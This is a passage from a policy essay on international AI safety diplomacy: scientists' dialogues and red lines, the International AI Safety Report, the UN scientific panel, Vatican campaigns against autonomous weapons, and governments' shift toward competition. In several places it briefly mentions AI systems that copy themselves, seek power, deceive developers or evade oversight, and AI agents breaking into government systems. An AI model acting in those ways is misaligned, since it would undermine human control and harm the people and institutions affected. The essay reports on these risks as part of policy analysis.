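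The British institute continued to test models under its new name. CEPA's *Britain sets AI safety standards* reports that the institute was the only body outside the United States that Anthropic allowed to assess the safety of Claude Mythos, a model the company considered too dangerous to release. Within a week, the institute publicly warned that Mythos could hack into previously secure critical infrastructure. A government that relied on companies' own tests could not have checked this independently.

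However, a company can refuse to cooperate. The *Financial Times* has also reported that Anthropic withheld its latest model from the institute, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. Liberal Democrat leader Ed Davey raised the report in Parliament with the prime minister, Andy Burnham. Sunak had argued in 2023 that companies should not be left to assess the safety of their own models, but he created the institute without the legal power to demand access to them.

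## AI scientists in international forums

Some of the scientists who signed the 2023 warnings have since worked on AI diplomacy. They write government-commissioned reports, negotiate joint statements with colleagues from rival countries, and sit on a United Nations panel. In these roles they can answer officials' questions and return the next year with new evidence, which signing an open letter does not allow. Governments have taken up some of their ideas for new reports and institutions but have made much less progress on limiting what companies may build.

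The same few scientists take part in almost all of these forums, so agreement between the forums is weaker evidence of scientific consensus than it looks. Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel, helped found a series of dialogues between Western and Chinese scientists, and publicly backed the 2025 call for "red lines". Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao, a Tsinghua University computer scientist, also helped found the dialogues and are senior advisers to the safety report. All three sat on the steering committee of the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), which sets out principles for testing and running AI systems.

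### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at Bletchley asked for a shared scientific assessment of general-purpose AI, and Bengio's team published the first edition in January 2025. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second in February, shortly before a summit in India.

Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated a representative to the report's advisory panel. China nominated one. The United States did not, and Bengio confirmed that it had declined to back the second edition after supporting the first. A team of more than 30 people writes the text. Outside specialists comment on early drafts, and then the countries' nominees, the senior advisers, companies and civil society groups comment on a combined one. The writers use these comments "where appropriate", so a government can object to a finding but can't remove it. (Governments have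 more power over the UN climate panel, whose summaries they approve line by line.)

The International AI Safety Report makes no policy recommendations. It describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may lock in measures that don't work, while those that wait for proof may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report leaves governments to decide which mistake would be worse.

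Where experts disagree, the report usually gives a range of views. It describes a slowdown, continued progress at the current rate and dramatic acceleration as all plausible for AI by 2030. The first edition reported that some experts considered loss of control implausible and others considered it likely. The senior advisers include both Geoffrey Hinton and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who expects AI to change society gradually, as earlier technologies did. A disclaimer states that the text does not necessarily represent the views of anyone who worked on it, including Bengio. The disclaimer probably makes it easier for sceptics to take part, though ministers can't tell from the list of contributors what each one believes.

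The report proposes no policies, so it has no recommendations to trace into a treaty. Its subject matter does appear in official statements, at least in the forewords that two ministers wrote for the 2026 edition, though neither foreword commits a government to anything. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, called global risk management frameworks "still immature" and mentioned "if-then" commitments, in which a company promises certain safeguards if a model reaches a certain level of ability. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, wrote that shared understanding would build trust and help people adopt AI, but named no specific dangers.

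An annual report can also go out of date quickly. In February 2026, Bengio and his co-writers said AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a human programmer about half an hour. In April, Bengio and other scientists signed a statement that frontier systems could finish coding work in hours that would take expert teams weeks. The claims are compatible because "reliably" is a demanding standard, but an official who read only the first would have been much less alarmed.

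### Dialogues between Western and Chinese scientists

The April statement came from the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Bengio, Yao, Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin, a Tsinghua professor and former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu, convened the first dialogue in October 2023. No government commissioned the dialogues, so participants are free to recommend any policy.

| Meeting | Main concern | Main proposals |
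|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Uncontrolled development of frontier AI | Coordinated action on safety research and governance |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Catastrophic misuse and loss of control | Five red lines; government registers of powerful models; a third of AI research budgets for safety |
| Venice, September 2024 | Catastrophes that no state can prevent alone | Emergency agreements; evidence of safety before release; research on verification |
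| Shanghai, July 2025 | AI systems that deceive their developers | Mandatory safety tests; verifiable global red lines; research on systems that are safe by design |
| London, April 2026 | Cyberattacks and biological misuse by criminals and terrorists | Legally required testing; delayed release of dangerous models; sharing information on threats |

The red lines in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) were unusually specific. No AI system should:

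- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance
- take actions that unduly increase its own power
- substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction
- carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks autonomously
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines

The scientists wanted to enforce these limits through trade. Countries would adopt matching rules, an international audit would check them, and access to global markets would depend on the result. On the outcome ladder, this would be a very strong binding commitment.

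In Venice, the scientists considered how states could check each other's promises, a problem that had also troubled the negotiators of 1946. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) proposed international funds for research on verification, including independent audits, software records and mechanisms built into AI chips. It also called for governments to keep cooperation on safety separate from their competition over AI.

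The London statement, which Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reproduces in full, was less demanding in some ways. Each leading AI country would develop its own ability to test models, so neither the United States nor China would have to let the other into its laboratories. The statement did not mention market access, and it mentioned loss of control only briefly, near the end. The change may have been tactical, since both governments fear terrorists, but cyberattacks had also become more urgent. The signatories expected people with minimal resources to gain some state-level hacking abilities within a year. They still wanted legal requirements for testing, and said that the United States and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate.

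### From the scientists' statements to official texts

Evidence of the dialogues' influence is most likely to be found in China. According to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, participants presented the Beijing and Shanghai statements to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm" about the Beijing statement. None of the five meetings took place in the United States. The organisers describe no similar session with American officials, although individual scientists may have briefed them privately.

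In July 2025, just after the Shanghai dialogue, the World AI Conference in the same city released a Global AI Governance Action Plan. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* lists the plan's safety provisions, several of which resemble what the scientists had asked for. Concordia AI is a Beijing AI safety organisation whose head signed the Shanghai statement.

| Scientists' proposal | Closest provision on the list |
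|---|---|
| A third of AI research budgets for safety (Beijing) | More investment in safety research |
| Incident reporting and contingency plans (Venice) | Emergency response and a global framework for sharing information on threats |
| Mutual recognition of safety frameworks (Venice) | Shared platforms for mutually recognised safety tests |
| Red lines backed by an international audit (Beijing) | None |

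The dates suggest that the scientists could have influenced the plan, but specialists had been discussing most of these ideas for years. Xi's 2023 governance initiative had called for testing AI systems and keeping them under human control before the scientists published their first statement. The conference, not the central government, issued the plan, and Concordia AI notes that no government body had publicly taken responsibility for carrying it out.

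The red lines made more progress at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which published a risk framework with Concordia AI that same month. The framework contains red lines and early-warning indicators for dangers such as cyberattacks, self-replication and deception, but it is non-binding guidance for developers. Two of the laboratory's researchers had signed the Venice statement, which proposed early-warning thresholds. However, the laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, had already suggested warning lines and red lines at the Shanghai conference in July 2024, two months before Venice, so the scientists may have got the idea of early warnings from the laboratory.

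ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, credits the scientists' statements with informing official negotiations. That could mean anything from a delegate reading a statement to a government copying a clause from it. The US-China incident channel of September 2026 corresponds more closely to what the scientists proposed, since they had called in Venice for incident reporting and in London for sharing threat information. But by then AI agents had broken into government systems, which gave officials a more immediate reason to want a channel.

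### Chinese experts and their government

Several Chinese signatories have close ties to the state. Fu Ying is a former vice foreign minister. Two signatories of the Shanghai statement worked at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-affiliated institute that advises on policy and helps set technical standards. Later that week, the institute updated a set of voluntary safety commitments that 22 Chinese companies had signed. The new version asked companies to prevent risks "in frontier fields", but Concordia AI complains that it did not define those risks.

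Leading Chinese experts also created the China AI Safety and Development Association, which presents itself as the counterpart of foreign AI safety institutes. In July 2025 an official from China's main economic planning agency publicly confirmed that its founders had government support. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) expect the association's handling of domestic problems and geopolitical tension to affect how people in China and abroad discuss frontier risks.

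Zheng Nanning, the Chinese scientist with the best-documented access to China's leaders, signed none of the first four dialogue statements. He briefed the Politburo, the Communist Party's 24 top officials, on AI in April 2025. Three months later he publicly warned that AI systems in charge of their own training could develop beyond human control. In July 2026 Xi used the phrase "loss of control" in a speech. Rebecca Arcesati, writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, considers this his first known mention of that risk specifically for AI.

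The public record doesn't show whether Zheng raised the danger with the Politburo, so it is unclear whether the briefing influenced the speech. In the same forum, Xiaomeng Lu suggests another explanation, that as Chinese models approached the frontier, China's leaders had more reason to show foreign audiences that they shared their concerns. Arcesati thinks Xi may not have meant "control" in the sense AI safety researchers do, because Chinese officials also use the word for political control and for reliance on domestic technology.

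Hinton also got access to senior officials. On 24 July 2025 he met Chen Jining, Shanghai's party secretary and a member of the Politburo, and during the conference a vice minister of science and technology. The official accounts don't record which dangers they discussed. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai hosts AI leaders ahead of WAIC* (2025) quotes Chen mainly on AI as a strategic priority for the city and on attracting experts to it. A Nobel laureate's visit gives prestige to a conference that promotes Chinese AI, so the officials had a reason to meet Hinton whether or not they agreed with him.

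### The United Nations panel

Governments at the UN clearly adopted an expert proposal. The secretary-general's advisory body on AI recommended an international scientific panel. Governments agreed to create it in September 2024, as part of the Global Digital Compact, and the General Assembly established it without a vote on 26 August 2025. Minkara, of the UN's Washington information centre, calls the panel the "direct product" of the advisory body's recommendation. One member of the advisory body, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, had also signed the first three dialogue statements.

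Existing political support for the idea helped the experts. Von der Leyen had proposed a similar panel in September 2023, a month before Guterres appointed the advisory body. A scientific panel also costs governments very little and makes no decisions for them.

Guterres chose 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates after three UN bodies had reviewed them, according to his *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. They serve for three years and do not represent their governments. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. According to Desmarais (2026), the United States and Paraguay voted against, while Russia, China and America's European allies voted in favour. Of the UN's 193 members, 72 did not record a vote.

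The list included two Americans, but the US delegate told the assembly, "We will not cede authority over AI" to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. She also said the selection was not transparent, Inquirer reports. Six months earlier, under the same president, the United States had let the resolution creating the panel pass without demanding a vote. Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) had argued that dialogue between scientists could make AI safety less political. That may be true of private meetings, but in this case governments argued over who the scientists were and who had picked them.

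The panel's powers were modest from the start. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) requires it to produce one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year and shorter thematic briefs. Members can assess how dangerous a capability is and probably how well existing safeguards work, but they can't tell governments to sign a treaty or pause development. A June 2025 negotiating draft already contained this restriction, so the American objections of February 2026 did not cause it.

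In July 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published a preliminary report, in which it warned that safeguards were not keeping pace with AI's capabilities. Bengio and his co-chair, the journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa, presented the report to governments in Geneva. Mila, the research institute Bengio founded, says the co-chairs described it as a common baseline for governments everywhere. The report is probably most useful to countries without their own AI companies or testing institutes, since American and Chinese officials have plenty of experts at home.

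The panel's next annual report will inform a second meeting in New York in May 2027. Until then, the panel can update governments up to twice a year, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*. These updates could help the panel keep up with a technology that changes within months.

### The call for red lines

On 22 September 2025, five months before her appointment to the UN panel, Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines in a speech at the opening of the General Assembly's high-level week. It urged governments to go much further and agree on clear and verifiable limits, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. The supporters included ten Nobel Prize winners, eight former heads of state and ministers, and more than 70 organisations, according to CoinGeek.

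One of those organisations was the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, whose chairman and director had signed the Beijing statement eighteen months earlier, as had Bengio. The idea of red lines therefore spread from the dialogues to a much larger group, partly through the same people. The larger group included former presidents and diplomats, who, unlike most computer scientists, know how to negotiate a treaty.

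Getting the idea into an agreement between governments was much harder. By early December 2026 the deadline was weeks away and Trump had just rejected "globalist" regulation of AI, so an agreement that included the United States looked very unlikely. The closest the United States and China have come is probably the principle Bessent reported from Shenzhen, that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. It has no known enforcement mechanism and doesn't cover any of the five Beijing red lines.

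The timetable was also ambitious. The campaigners gave governments about fifteen months to negotiate binding limits and a way to enforce them. By comparison, the UN took seventeen months to appoint the members of a scientific panel after agreeing to create it.

The campaign may still have somewhat affected what leaders say. Lu names its signatories as an example of the foreign audiences that China's leaders want to reassure. But those leaders also had other audiences in mind, especially developing countries choosing between Chinese and American AI.

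### Does disagreement among scientists weaken their influence?

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize, with Hinton and Bengio. He has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI threatens humanity's survival. All three look equally qualified to a minister, so it is hard to know whom to believe, and a government that doesn't want to regulate AI can quote LeCun. Haas's theory implies that specialists have the most influence when they agree. The physicists of 1945 lost influence when Groves publicly contradicted them about Soviet progress.

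Defenders of the International AI Safety Report can reply that it records such disagreements openly. Officials will hear from sceptics anyway, and would trust the report less if it omitted their views. Critics can also catch mistakes. A wider review in 1946, for example, might have caught the flaw in Oppenheimer's idea of denaturing reactor fuel before his committee published it.

But including a wide range of expert views can make the reports less useful for deciding policy. It may be accurate to report that experts consider loss of control anything from implausible to likely, but a minister could use that range to justify almost any policy. The dialogues produce clearer advice, partly because people who dismiss the danger are unlikely to take part. Bengio chairs the reports, which avoid policy advice, but he also signs statements that give it. People who distrust the statements may therefore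 distrust the reports as well, even though sceptics helped write them.

There is little direct evidence on how officials react to scientific disagreement about AI, but the diplomatic record suggests it isn't the main obstacle to cooperation. Twenty-eight governments signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, when scientists disagreed just as publicly. When the United States opposed the UN panel, its delegate talked about authority, authoritarian governments and the selection process. The administration may have had other reasons, but more agreement among scientists would not have addressed the ones it gave.

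Disagreement among scientists probably weakens some proposals more than others. The best-known dispute, over whether AI could escape human control, matters a great deal for a ban on self-improving systems. The London proposals don't depend on settling that dispute between LeCun and his fellow prizewinners, because someone who finds the idea of losing control absurd can still worry about criminals using AI to shut down a hospital.

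## The Vatican and other religious leaders in AI diplomacy

The Holy See, the government of the Catholic Church, has diplomatic access that scientists and campaign groups lack. It has diplomatic relations with more than 180 states and is a permanent observer at the United Nations, where it can speak in debates but not vote. It is also a full party to some weapons treaties, and can submit proposals and take part in decisions under them on the same terms as the United States or Russia. For more than a decade it has hosted the Minerva Dialogues, private talks between religious leaders and the heads of the AI industry, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Pope's Historic Encyclical*.

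The Holy See has almost nothing to bargain with, since a government that ignores it loses no market or military ally. Since 2020 it has called for ethical principles, a binding treaty on AI and a ban on autonomous weapons. Companies and leaders of other religions have accepted the principles, but governments have not agreed to the ban.

### The Rome Call

On 28 February 2020 the Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican institute that deals with science and ethics, signed the Rome Call for AI Ethics with Microsoft, IBM, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and Italy's innovation ministry. The Call has no inspectors or penalties. Digital Watch's *Call for AI Ethics signed in Vatican* lists its six principles: transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy.

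Other religions joined later. In January 2023 Pope Francis received Jewish and Muslim delegations that included Rabbi Eliezer Simha Weisz and Sheikh Abdallah bin Bayyah (Holy See (2023)). The technology company Cisco and Justin Welby, then Archbishop of Canterbury, signed in 2024. That July, leaders of several Asian religions, including Buddhism and Hinduism, signed in Hiroshima. The Vatican organised the event with help from bin Bayyah's Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace, a commission of Israel's Chief Rabbinate, and the Japanese branch of the interfaith network Religions for Peace.

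One objection to the Rome Call is that the companies gave up nothing by signing it. Microsoft had published six AI principles in 2018: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. The Rome Call's six are nearly the same, so Microsoft promised the Vatican roughly what it had already promised its customers. It also gained a respected partner. The Wall Street Journal's *Vatican Advisory Group Issues Call for AI Ethics* (2020) reported that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had met Francis the year before and was due to present the document to him.

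The organisers described the Rome Call as "a first step" and an attempt to develop a common language for AI ethics (Rome Call's *The Call for AI Ethics was signed in Rome*). They hoped to build a movement that included public institutions, industries and other groups. A year later the academy's president, Archbishop Vincenzo Paglia, noted that "the family of signatories has grown" (Vatican News' *PAV marks first anniversary of Rome Call AI document* (2021)).

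This answer is reasonable for the religious signatories, since rabbis, imams and Buddhist priests had no product to advertise and rarely sign anything together. It is weaker for the companies, because a longer list of signatories doesn't show that any company behaved differently. To answer the objection, the organisers would need an example of a company that dropped a product or accepted an outside audit because it had signed.

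### From principles to treaties

Francis asked governments for much more than he had asked of companies. The table lists the main Vatican texts after the Rome Call.

| Date | Text | What it asked for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2024 | Francis's message for the World Day of Peace | A binding international treaty on the development and use of AI |
| 14 June 2024 | Francis's address to the G7 summit | A ban on lethal autonomous weapons |
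| 28 January 2025 | *Antiqua et Nova*, a note by two Vatican departments | Human responsibility for decisions made with AI, and limits on its use in war |
| 25 May 2026 | Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* | International regulation, independent audits and strict limits on AI in war |
| 30 October 2026 | Leo's address to a Vatican conference on AI | Steps to ban lethal autonomous weapons, shared rules and independent oversight |
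| 19 November 2026 | Position paper for a UN weapons conference | A legally binding agreement, with a moratorium until then |

The Council of Europe adopted a binding AI treaty in May 2024, less than five months after the World Day of Peace. Work on the treaty had begun long before Francis first requested one in his message for that day, so his request can't have caused it. The Holy See took part in the negotiations as an observer, but the treaty leaves out national defence, the subject on which the Vatican has pressed hardest.

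Francis was the first pope to address a G7 summit, where he told the leaders that no machine should ever choose to take a human life. In their communiqué, the leaders called for the responsible military use of AI but did not propose a ban. The Vatican had access that few campaigners get, but it reached only the agenda stage of the outcome ladder.

His successor, Leo XIV, made AI a priority from the start. According to The Pillar's *‘Magnifica humanitas’* (2026), he took his name mainly because Leo XIII had responded to the industrial revolution in an 1891 encyclical (a formal teaching letter), and he considered AI another such revolution. In *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV (2026) wrote that humanity faces a choice between building a new Tower of Babel and building a city together. McElwee reported for Reuters that Leo wanted international regulation to slow the development of AI. Leo argued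 that private companies, often working across borders, now drive that development with more resources than many governments have, which, if true, means one country's laws would not be enough.

Most of the encyclical is about human dignity, work and truth. Where Peter Is' *Leo's First Encyclical* points out that the document does not end with policy prescriptions. A diplomat could not have turned it into a draft treaty. Leo had also just created a commission on AI, but its job is to coordinate the Church's work.

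He presented the encyclical beside Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic. Olah told the audience that AI companies face incentives that "can sometimes conflict with doing the right thing", and asked religious communities and governments to push events in a better direction (RNS's *Pope Leo takes aim at big tech in sweeping encyclical on AI* (2026)). The warning may have been more credible coming from an insider. But the objection to the Rome Call applies here too, because appearing with a pope who held similar views was useful to Anthropic. The company had objected to military use of its models for mass surveillance and autonomous killing, and was fighting the US military in court at the time (Gulf News' *Pope urges ‘disarming’ of artificial intelligence in major manifesto*).

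### The campaign to ban autonomous weapons

The Vatican's campaign against lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, is the clearest test of its influence. The Vatican made the same request repeatedly, and governments had to accept or reject it in November 2026.

On 26 September 2023 the Holy See's foreign minister, Archbishop Paul Gallagher, asked the UN General Assembly for a pause on these weapons long enough to negotiate an agreement (The Star's *Vatican presses world leaders at UN to work on rules* (2023)). He was not the first to propose this, as campaigners had worked on the issue for a decade and UN Secretary-General Guterres had already recommended a binding ban by 2026. The Holy See (2025) later urged all UN members to support Guterres's deadline, so the Vatican was following the UN at least on the timetable.

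Most governments seemed sympathetic. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly passed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, and a year later it passed another by 164 to 6, according to Glavcom, a Ukrainian news site. Neither resolution was binding. The forum for negotiating binding rules was the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties, including the Holy See. The parties were to meet in Geneva in November 2026 to decide whether to start negotiations.

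The Vatican lobbied for months before the weapons talks in Geneva. In February 2026 it renewed its call for a moratorium on AI weapons development at the Conference on Disarmament, a separate negotiating body in the same city (Crux, *Holy See renews call for moratorium on AI weapons development*, 2026). Guterres and the president of the Red Cross issued a joint appeal in August. On 30 October Pope Leo said that AI must be "disarmed" and encouraged the states going to Geneva to act (Silverman, *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks*, 2026). He also complained that governments were not doing enough to regulate AI (El Diario de Sonora, *El papa León XIV insta a prohibir las armas autónomas letales*, 2026).

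According to Vatican News' *Santa Sede*, the Holy See's position paper for the conference argued that obeying the laws of war is necessary but not enough, because those laws don't settle whether anyone may delegate killing to a machine. Technical experts seldom make this argument. The Holy See holds that moral judgement requires a conscience, even though a machine can calculate.

If soldiers hit the wrong person in 2 per cent of strikes and an autonomous weapon did so in 1 per cent, someone who opposes the weapon because it makes mistakes should probably accept it. The Holy See would still refuse. A general could reply that refusing means more dead civilians, and I don't think the appeal to conscience fully answers him. The paper's other arguments don't depend on conscience. Programming errors, cyberattacks or rival algorithms reacting to each other could escalate a conflict before anybody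 could stop it, and if nobody has time to refuse a strike, human supervision is only nominal. Officials who care mainly about national power also have reason to worry about that.

The Holy See also invoked the Martens clause, a principle in the laws of war that the "dictates of public conscience" protect people even where no treaty does. But the public does not clearly oppose fully autonomous weapons. In the nine-country survey on military AI, only British respondents, on average, rated such a weapon as more inappropriate than appropriate.

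### Where the demand stopped

The conference ended shortly before 5 a.m. on 21 November. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan (Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*). Because the convention works by consensus, the supporters had to settle for a mandate to keep working on possible rules until 2028. Countries agreed "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may create no legal obligations, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which cites the *Guardian*.

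The demand therefore made it onto the agenda and into official wording, but it did not lead to a binding commitment. It arguably did not lead to a new institution either, since government experts had been discussing the subject under the same convention for years. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a significant achievement but accepted that others might find it disappointing.

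The Holy See's participation in the negotiations was of limited use. Because decisions required consensus, it had the same formal power as Russia to block them. That power helped Russia, which wanted to prevent an agreement, but it could not help the Holy See create one.

It is also hard to attribute any part of the outcome to the Vatican. The UN secretary-general, the Red Cross, campaign groups and a large majority of states all wanted binding rules, and any of them could have kept the subject on the agenda. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a treaty. All of them except New Zealand have a strong Catholic tradition, but Austria, Brazil, Ireland and Mexico also led the effort for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, so their general enthusiasm for disarmament explains the pattern at least as well as Vatican influence does. A diplomat's record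 of a papal envoy changing a government's instructions would be much better evidence of that influence.

Supporters could now negotiate a treaty elsewhere. InfoCom, a Greek technology site, reports that some observers and former military officials want states to be ready for a process that doesn't require the consent of all 128 parties. Governments negotiated the bans on landmines and nuclear weapons this way. The Holy See was among the first to ratify the nuclear ban, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. A treaty on autonomous weapons without the United States, Russia and Israel might make the weapons less acceptable but wouldn't stop the countries that most want to build them.

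The Arms Control Association notes that realist thinkers give religious actors no role in international relations. Pope Leo rejects what he calls a "false realism" that treats war as inevitable. The result in Geneva supports a weaker version of the realist view, in which religious leaders can add to the pressure on governments but can't overcome a major military power's objections.

### Do religious messages persuade believers or politicians?

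There is very little evidence on whether religious leaders' warnings about AI change believers' views or legislators' votes. No experiment seems to have compared how believers respond to the same warning from a religious leader and from someone else, and there is no well-documented case of a legislator changing a vote because of a religious leader's warning. A politician quoting the pope is weak evidence that the pope influenced them, and the same is true of ministers who quote scientists.

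The nearest comparison is climate change. In 2015, Francis published *Laudato Si'*, an encyclical on the environment, and the communication researcher Nan Li and her colleagues studied how Americans responded. Liberals who had heard of the encyclical were more concerned about climate change than other liberals, but conservatives who had heard of it were less concerned than other conservatives. Conservative Catholics who knew about it also rated the pope as less credible on the subject. People who already disagreed with him may have paid more attention to the news, but the results give little reason to think Catholics adopt a pope's opinions on policy when their political side disagrees.

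AI was less partisan than climate change when Leo was elected, so he may have started with a better chance of persuading people, but that chance is shrinking in the United States. According to IBTimes UK's *Pope Leo's Warning About AI Weapons Reveals a Wider Divide* (2026), Leo told reporters in September 2026 that experts' concerns about AI were not "fake news", while Trump has called such warnings a "hoax". The two had already fallen out over the war in Iran, and Trump had called the pope "terrible for Foreign Policy". Republican Catholics now get opposite cues from the leaders of their party and their church. The US bishops' conference has published a background paper on the encyclical and war (USCCB's *Magnifica Humanitas and Warfare in the Age of AI* (2026)), which might reach some of these Catholics through people they trust more on politics.

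Evangelical leaders are better placed to influence a Republican president, because their followers are among his most loyal voters. The Southern Baptist Convention's public policy arm published a statement of principles on AI in 2019. In May 2025 two pastors with ties to Trump, Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, wrote him an open letter about the dangers of smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control. Clergy of several faiths have since signed petitions against superintelligence.

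In their letter to Trump, Moore and Rodriguez supported the rapid development of AI tools that could cure diseases or solve practical problems, and objected only to autonomous systems beyond human control. They did not ask him to give up the technology race. This made the letter easier for the White House to receive politely, but it also let Trump agree with the part about useful tools without changing anything. Sixteen months later, he was still reluctant to add new guardrails.

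## The turn from safety to competition in 2024 and 2025

Scientists and religious leaders kept asking for stricter rules through 2024 and 2025, but several governments moved the other way. Britain and the United States removed "safety" from the names of their testing institutes, the Trump administration set out to win the AI race, and the European Union took steps to delay parts of its AI law. Trump's election explains most of the American changes, but some changes came months before the vote.

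### What governments signed at three summits

Governments at Bletchley wrote mostly about danger. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023) mentions possible catastrophe and "unintended issues of control", in which a system doesn't do what people intended. The signatories were already concerned about growth too, and agreed to consider a "pro-innovation" approach to regulation.

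The hosts of the Seoul summit of May 2024 planned a wider agenda that covered innovation and sharing AI's benefits as well as safety (UK Government's *UK and Republic of Korea to build on legacy of Bletchley Park*). The leaders of ten countries and the EU then called safety, innovation and inclusivity "interrelated goals" (Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024)).

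The next day, however, ministers from 27 countries and the EU described the dangers in more detail than the Bletchley signatories had. They said a model could pose a severe risk if it could help non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They also planned to identify the thresholds at which such risks would be severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France.

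The Paris statement of February 2025 contains no thresholds. The Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) gives the text as it stood three days before the summit. The statement's priorities include wider access to AI, thriving innovation and sustainability. "Safe" appears in a list with six other adjectives. The signatories commended the earlier summits, but the only specific danger they promised to keep addressing was AI's effect on "information integrity", mainly through false information.

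| | Bletchley, November 2023 | Seoul ministers, May 2024 | Paris, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses of the word "frontier" | 8 | 13 | 0 |
| Worst danger named | Catastrophic harm | Help with weapons, or evading human oversight | Harm to information integrity |
| Main plans | Shared research and risk-based policies | Thresholds for severe risk | A public-interest AI platform, and observatories for jobs and energy |

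The texts differ in length, but that can't explain a count of zero. The number of signatories may explain part of the change, since 60 countries signed in Paris and a group that large can more easily agree on weaker wording. China signed in Paris but had not joined the ministers' statement in Seoul. However, China and India had both signed at Bletchley, so their presence alone didn't rule out stronger wording.

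The host probably mattered more. The Bletchley signatories expected "future international AI Safety Summits", but by May 2024 the leaders in Seoul looked forward to an "AI Action Summit". The title had therefore lost the word "safety" almost six months before the American election. French organisers hoped the event would attract investment in Europe's AI industry, according to Dayton Daily News' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit* (2025). That gave President Emmanuel Macron as good a reason to focus on investment as Sunak had to focus on safety, which gave Britain an international role.

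### Vance's speech and the refusals to sign

Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit on 11 February that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," he said (Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025)). He still wanted international rules, but ones that would help companies build AI. He warned that America would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies.

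Vance argued that the people who most want regulation often already have an advantage in the market. When a huge company asks for safety rules, he said, politicians should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. In 2023, by contrast, Sunak had argued that leaders should take the risks seriously because the companies building AI were warning about them. The company heads' signatures had made the extinction statement more persuasive to Sunak's government, but they later gave the Trump administration a reason to dismiss such warnings. Vance's suspicion is reasonable, but it doesn't apply to academics such as Bengio, who have no market position to protect.

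He did respond to a more common worry, the loss of jobs. He said that AI would never replace human beings and that American workers would have a "seat at the table" when the government made major decisions. This was probably the better choice politically, because most voters know more about jobs than about systems that evade oversight.

Neither the United States nor Britain signed the Paris statement. The Americans gave no reason, but the British said the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and didn't deal adequately with harder questions about national security, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Britain's explanation suggests it wanted the statement to cover more of the dangers, while Vance wanted governments to talk less about them, a contradiction that Law Gazette also noted.

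Many people doubted the British explanation. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, found it hard to identify what the government disagreed with. The prime minister's office denied that it was following Washington. American influence is unproven but plausible, because Trump was imposing tariffs on steel at the time and Britain wanted good relations with him. UKAI, a trade body, welcomed the refusal partly because it would preserve opportunities to work with American partners.

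### New names for the institutes

Three days after Vance's speech, the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK Government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the institute would concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse images. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start.

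The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced on 3 June 2025 that the American institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick complained that people had used national security as an excuse for "censorship and regulations". CAISI would still sign voluntary agreements with developers and test their models for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

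### The American plan and the European delay

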